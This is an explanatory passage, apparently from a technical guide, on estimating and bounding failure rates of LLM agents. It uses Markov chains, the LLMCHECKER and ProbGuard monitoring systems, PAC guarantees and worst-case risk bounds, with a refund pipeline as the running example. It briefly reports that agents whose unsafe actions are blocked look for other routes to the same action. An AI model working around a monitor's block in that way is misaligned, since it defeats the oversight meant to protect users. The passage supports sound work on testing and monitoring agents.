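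Estimating the probability of 0.005 to within 0.002 takes about 4,800 recorded steps, or 480 runs. Counting the wrong payments in 480 runs also gives the failure rate to within about two percentage points, without a model. The precision is the same because both methods produce the same estimate. If 24 of the 480 runs end wrongly and 456 correctly, the estimated transition probabilities are 24/4,800 and 456/4,800, and the chain's failure rate is 24/(24 + 456), which is the observed rate. The same is true of a chain with any number of states, as long as the engineer estimates every transition by counting in complete runs, because the chain's expected number of visits to each state then equals the recorded average.

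A model is therefore more useful for other questions, such as how a change to the agent would affect its failure rate. Suppose a new check catches four in five wrong payments and sends the agent back to work. The probability of a wrong payment falls to 0.001 per step, the probability of continuing rises to 0.904, and the final failure rate is 0.001/0.096, or 1.04%. The check alone would narrowly miss the shop's target. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* gives a general formula for the effect of such small changes and recommends using it to decide which ones deserve a new test. On simulated traces held out from fitting, its chains predicted the success rate at each step limit to within 5.3 percentage points. It leaves tests on raw benchmark traces to future work.

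### Three kinds of error

*Estimation error* comes from having too few traces. For one trace set in *Measuring the Unmeasurable*, the estimated probability of finishing successfully from the state "retry" was 3.4%, with a 95% interval from 0.4% to 9.2%. The interval is wide because the agent rarely entered that state.

*Abstraction error* comes from merging histories that lead to different behaviour. Suppose 10% of requests involve new bank details, and the agent makes a wrong payment with probability 0.041 per step on these and 0.001 on the rest. The average is 0.005, so a chain with a single working state still gives the correct overall failure rate of 5%, even though the true rates are 41% for requests with new bank details and 1% for the others. A monitor that relied on this chain would assign the same risk to every unfinished run, and more data would not correct the error.

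Whether a test detects this kind of error depends on which feature of the traces it checks. *Measuring the Unmeasurable* simulated 15 sets of traces in which the next step depended on the previous state as well as the current one. Comparing how long successful runs took did not reject the fitted chain for any set, but testing whether the previous state helped to predict the next state rejected it for all 15.

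*Omission error* comes from outputs or states that the model leaves out. If a payment provider returns an unusual error in 1% of runs, there is a 74% chance that 30 recorded runs contain no example of it. A chain built from runs without the error would have no state for it and no information about what the agent does after it.

### Building a chain from token probabilities

An engineer who can read a language model's token probabilities does not need to estimate them from samples. *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* describes a tool, LLMCHECKER, that builds a tree of possible continuations from one prompt, with each text as a state. At each state the tool keeps the most probable next tokens until their total probability reaches a threshold α, or until it has kept k tokens. It sends the remaining probability to a terminal state and repeats the process up to a fixed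 length. A scoring program then labels each text with a number, such as a count of male and female terms, and Storm computes the probability that a PCTL formula about those labels holds.

One experiment gave several small models the prompt "The player won because" and had them generate five more tokens, with α = 0.8 and k = 15. For Mistral-7B, the chain had about 255,000 states, and building and checking it took more than 13 hours. Text leaning towards male terms had a probability of 3.65%, compared with 0.30% for female terms. Another experiment used the opening words of the novel *Lolita* to test for copied text. The probability of closely matching the original was 33% for Gemma-7B and 6% for Gemma-2B. These chains had only about 1,800 states because the tool kept at most five tokens at each step.

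The calculation is exact for the shortened tree, but the terminal state can hold most of the model's probability. With α = 0.8, the tree may retain as little as 0.8^5, or 33%, of the probability after five tokens, and even less where the limit of 15 tokens applies first. The figures of 3.65% and 0.30% are therefore lower bounds, and the omitted continuations could in principle reverse their order. A result of zero would likewise show only that no such text is among the continuations the tool kept.

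The model checker can calculate the size of this omission error. The probability of reaching the terminal state is the total probability of everything left out, and counting that state as a failure gives a valid upper limit on the probability of failure. Keeping that limit small takes a lot of computation, though. To keep the omitted probability below 1% over a 100-token reply, the tool could discard only about 0.01% at each token. Even over two tokens, raising k from 9 to 32,000 for Gemma-2B increased the number of states from 499 to 9,637, and the measured probability rose from 0.4% to 0.5%.

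The guarantee also covers only one exact prompt. Replacing "player" with a near-synonym such as "athlete" or "contestant" changed the results noticeably. The method would suit the refund pipeline's decision call if the call returned a single word, because the token probabilities would then give the exact chance of each decision for a given request. The method does not cover how a database or a customer will respond.

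*Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) applies PCTL checking to sequences of actions, for models that choose each action from the current state alone. Histories that lead to the same state can then share one state in the chain without abstraction error. The payment call could meet this condition if its prompt contained only the order number and the approved amount.

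### Learning a chain from traces

For agents that use tools, the model usually has to be learned from recorded runs. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that learns a Markov chain this way and uses it to monitor an agent while it works. Experts first choose a few yes-or-no conditions. For a household robot, these might be whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether it has been away for more than ten minutes. Each combination of answers is a state, so n conditions give at most 2^n states. The experts also rule out impossible combinations and impossible moves between states.

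The system counts how often each state follows another. In one example, the robot turned the stove on in 31 of 184 moves from the state "stove off, in the kitchen", or about 17%. The system also uses *Laplace smoothing*, adding 1 to the count of every move that the experts consider possible, so that it does not treat such a move as impossible merely because no trace contains it.

Smoothing can dominate the result when data are scarce. Suppose the agent with a 5% failure rate completes all 30 recorded runs correctly. Plain counts give a failure rate of zero. Adding 1 to each count gives 31 correct endings and one wrong payment, so the chain's failure rate is 1/32, or 3.1%. The data alone are compatible with any rate up to about 9.5%.

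During a run, PRISM computes the probability of never reaching an unsafe state from the current one. If this probability falls below a threshold θ, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt. To handle deadlines, such as stopping within ten seconds of a yellow light, the system adds a countdown to each state and treats states with an expired countdown as unsafe.

Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested the monitor on a household agent that used GPT-4o-mini at temperature zero, and learned each task's chain from 30 traces. The last column of the table gives unsafe runs as a share of runs that were either unsafe or completed, assuming no run was both.

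| Monitor | Unsafe | Completed | Unsafe share |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.6% | 59.4% | 41% |
| Stop below θ = 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% | 34% |
| Stop below θ = 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% | 20% |
| Stop below θ = 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% | 20% |
| Warn below θ = 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% | 23% |

The monitor's predictions are informative, because stopping runs at random would have left the unsafe share at about 41%. Raising the threshold from 0.7 to 0.9 seems to have added little, because it halved both unsafe runs and completed tasks. Warnings worked much better than stopping runs, since they cut unsafe runs by about two thirds and preserved 80% of the completed tasks. However, an unsafe rate of 14% would still be far too high for payments.

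The second set of experiments used Apollo, a driving system without a language model. The monitor predicted every violation. At θ = 0.7, it predicted one violation 38.7 seconds in advance, but it also raised an alarm in every safe scenario. At θ = 0.3, it raised no false alarms, and its longest warning came 15.8 seconds in advance. Some warnings at this setting were much shorter, including one of 0.01 seconds.

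*Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) extracts compact state machines from agents' traces and uses them to predict next steps and failures and to stop runs early.

### What a PAC bound covers

ProbGuard comes with a theorem of a kind known as *probably approximately correct*, or PAC. Let p be the agent's true probability of staying safe and p̂ the probability computed from the learned chain. With enough traces,

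P(|p̂ − p| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ,

where the outer probability concerns which traces the engineer happens to collect. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues calculated the requirements for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. Estimating one probability of reaching an unsafe state takes between 185 and 1,016 traces with plain counts. The lower figure is the same as the number Hoeffding's inequality requires for estimating a failure rate directly to within ten percentage points, so the chain brings no saving here.

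A stronger version of the theorem uses smoothing and covers a whole family of properties at once. The number of traces it requires increases with the square of a *conditioning number*, which measures how much small errors in the transitions can grow into errors in the final answer. For the household tasks, the conditioning number ranged from 1 to 481, and the stronger guarantee took between 530 and 100,000 traces. For the driving tasks, it was between 10 million and 100 million because the car remained in the same abstract state more than 99.9% of the time, which made the guarantee infeasible.

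Wang, Poskitt and colleagues used 30 traces per task in their experiments, so neither guarantee applies to the chains they tested. They acknowledge this and present the results as evidence of practical usefulness. An ε of 0.1 would also be too large for the shop, since ten percentage points is ten times its total failure allowance.

More importantly, the theorem covers only the error in estimating transition probabilities from counts. Its proof assumes that the agent is a Markov chain on the states the experts chose. If the conditions fail to distinguish new bank details from old ones, the learned chain can converge to probabilities that are wrong for both groups. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee does not cover an inadequate abstraction.

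Smoothing reduces one kind of omission error by giving unseen moves a positive probability. But it depends on the experts having listed the possible moves correctly, and the learning algorithm still leaves out any state that appears in no trace. The distribution of requests also matters, because the algorithm samples inputs uniformly by default, whereas a shop receives some kinds of request much more often than others.

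### How an intervention changes the process

ProbGuard learns its chain from runs without a monitor and does not update it during use. If the monitor only stops runs, the chain can still describe the agent until the monitor stops it. The engineer can add a "stopped" state, redirect the risky states to it, and calculate how often the monitored agent will fail, stop or finish.

A warning is different because it becomes part of the agent's context. Two runs may both be in the state "stove on, outside the kitchen", but an agent that has just read a warning will probably behave differently from one that has not. The chain treats both runs as being in the same state, so its predictions after a warning are still for an agent that has not read one. In the household results, the warnings often helped, but the original chain could not have predicted by how much.

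Blocking an action can also lead the agent to look for another way to do the same thing. Dantas and colleagues say this is why blocking most unsafe actions on τ-bench left so few tasks both safe and correct. A chain learned before the monitor existed would include few such workarounds, if any.

The shop should therefore treat the pipeline and its monitor as a new agent and test them together. It could learn a new chain from the monitored runs, but those runs would not show what would have happened without the interventions. If the monitor stops every run that enters a certain state, the shop cannot tell from new traces whether stopping was necessary. It could find out safely by letting such runs continue in a simulator that makes no real payments.

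### Worst-case bounds for a single run

Some of the uncertainty in a run comes from tools rather than the agent's choices. For example, a program that removes personal data from a document may miss some of it. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues, 2026) calculates the risk of an action from the sequence of tool calls that led to it. Its model is a graph, not a Markov chain. The graph contains facts, such as "this file is sensitive", and rules in the logic language Datalog that derive new facts from old ones.

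In the paper's example, an agent redacts file A, combines the result with file B and prepares to email it to an outside company. File A is sensitive with probability 0.9, file B with probability 0.2, and the redaction fails with probability 0.1. If these events are independent, the redacted file is still sensitive with probability 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, and the combined file with probability 0.09 + 0.2 − 0.09 × 0.2 = 0.272.

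These events may not be independent, so Solko-Breslin and colleagues look for the highest risk that any joint distribution with these probabilities could produce. Redaction might fail only when file A is sensitive, which would raise the risk from file A from 0.09 to 0.1. File B might be sensitive only in the other cases, so the two risks would add up to 0.3. A monitor that blocks emails with a risk of 0.3 or more would block this one, but would allow it if it calculated the risk assuming independence.

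Finding the exact maximum means considering every combination of facts, and n facts have 2^n combinations. The practical method keeps only the probabilities of single facts and pairs of facts, so the problem grows roughly with the square of the number of facts. The method is *sound* in the title's sense because dropping the other constraints can raise the computed risk above the true maximum but never lower it below.

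The word also depends on several assumptions. The stated probabilities, or their ranges, must be correct. If they come from tests of a tool, they have a confidence level of their own. The rules must describe what each tool does, which is hard when an agent writes and runs its own scripts. The attacker must be unable to make the tools fail more often, and any correlations the engineer declares must be real. Solko-Breslin and colleagues state these conditions and leave it to others to validate their assumption about attackers.

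The experiment used recorded command-line and tool-use tasks, with randomly generated probabilities for the classifiers and redaction failures. At a risk threshold of 0.5 on the command-line tasks, the method blocked every action whose exact worst-case risk exceeded the threshold, and no others. Sampling that assumed independence caught only 70% of these actions. The method's average calculation took about 0.2 seconds. These results show that the faster calculation closely approximates the exact one, but they provide no direct evidence about how many leaks it would prevent, because actions were judged by their calculated risk and not by whether data leaked. The experiment also excluded tasks with more than 12 input facts and rules, because the exact calculation was infeasible for them.

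Assuming independence can also make the estimate too high. When the engineer knew that all the input files were positively correlated, 39% of the actions that the independence method blocked at a threshold of 0.2 were safe by this definition, compared with 2% of those the new method blocked.

For the refund pipeline's five calls, the worst case is the sum of their additive budgets. The bound is less helpful for a mistake followed by a check. If the pipeline selects a wrong account in 1% of runs and the check fails in 5%, the worst case is that 1% of runs have an uncaught wrong account, because the check might fail on exactly those runs. The shop can multiply the two rates only if it measured the 5% on runs where the wrong account was selected.

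The worst-case risk becomes uninformative over long runs. If an agent combines 100 files that each have a 1% chance of being sensitive, the worst-case risk is 100%, compared with 63% if the files are independent. The method also takes the agent's actions as given. It can help decide whether to allow the next email, but it doesn't estimate how often the agent will try to send a dangerous one, so it cannot replace a failure rate over sampled requests.

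### When a model beats direct sampling

A model can greatly reduce testing when a rare failure consists of common steps. Suppose the refund pipeline guesses the order number after three database timeouts in a row, and 2% of lookups time out. If the timeouts are independent, the pipeline guesses in 0.02³ of requests, or 8 in a million. A record of 5,000 lookups contains about 100 timeouts, which is enough to roughly estimate the timeout rate. Showing directly that the pipeline guesses no more often than 8 times in a million would take about 375,000 runs without such a failure.

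The saving depends on how the model treats retries. Suppose 2% of first lookups time out, but a lookup that follows a timeout times out half the time because the database is overloaded. The true rate of three timeouts in a row is 0.02 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 5,000 in a million. A model with one state for all lookups would use the average timeout rate of 3.4% and predict about 39 in a million, which is more than 100 times too low. Separate states for first tries and retries would correct this, but the engineer has to think of adding them or discover the need by testing whether states before the current one help predict the next.

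Checking many properties on one model is convenient, but recorded runs are also enough to answer many questions about what happened in them. The model is more useful for questions about a half-finished run, a changed component or a run with no time limit. *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?* (2016) found that learning a model may be less effective than statistical model checking given the same amount of time. It also notes that a learned model can be used to check properties without a time limit, which are difficult to check from finite runs.

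Direct sampling is better when failures depend on details that a small set of states would lose, such as an ambiguous sentence in a complaint. It is also better for deciding whether to accept a finished pipeline. The shop could use a chain to choose the step limit and where to place a check, then run the revised pipeline on 299 new requests. That test requires independent, representative requests and a reliable judge, but no assumption about which histories behave alike.
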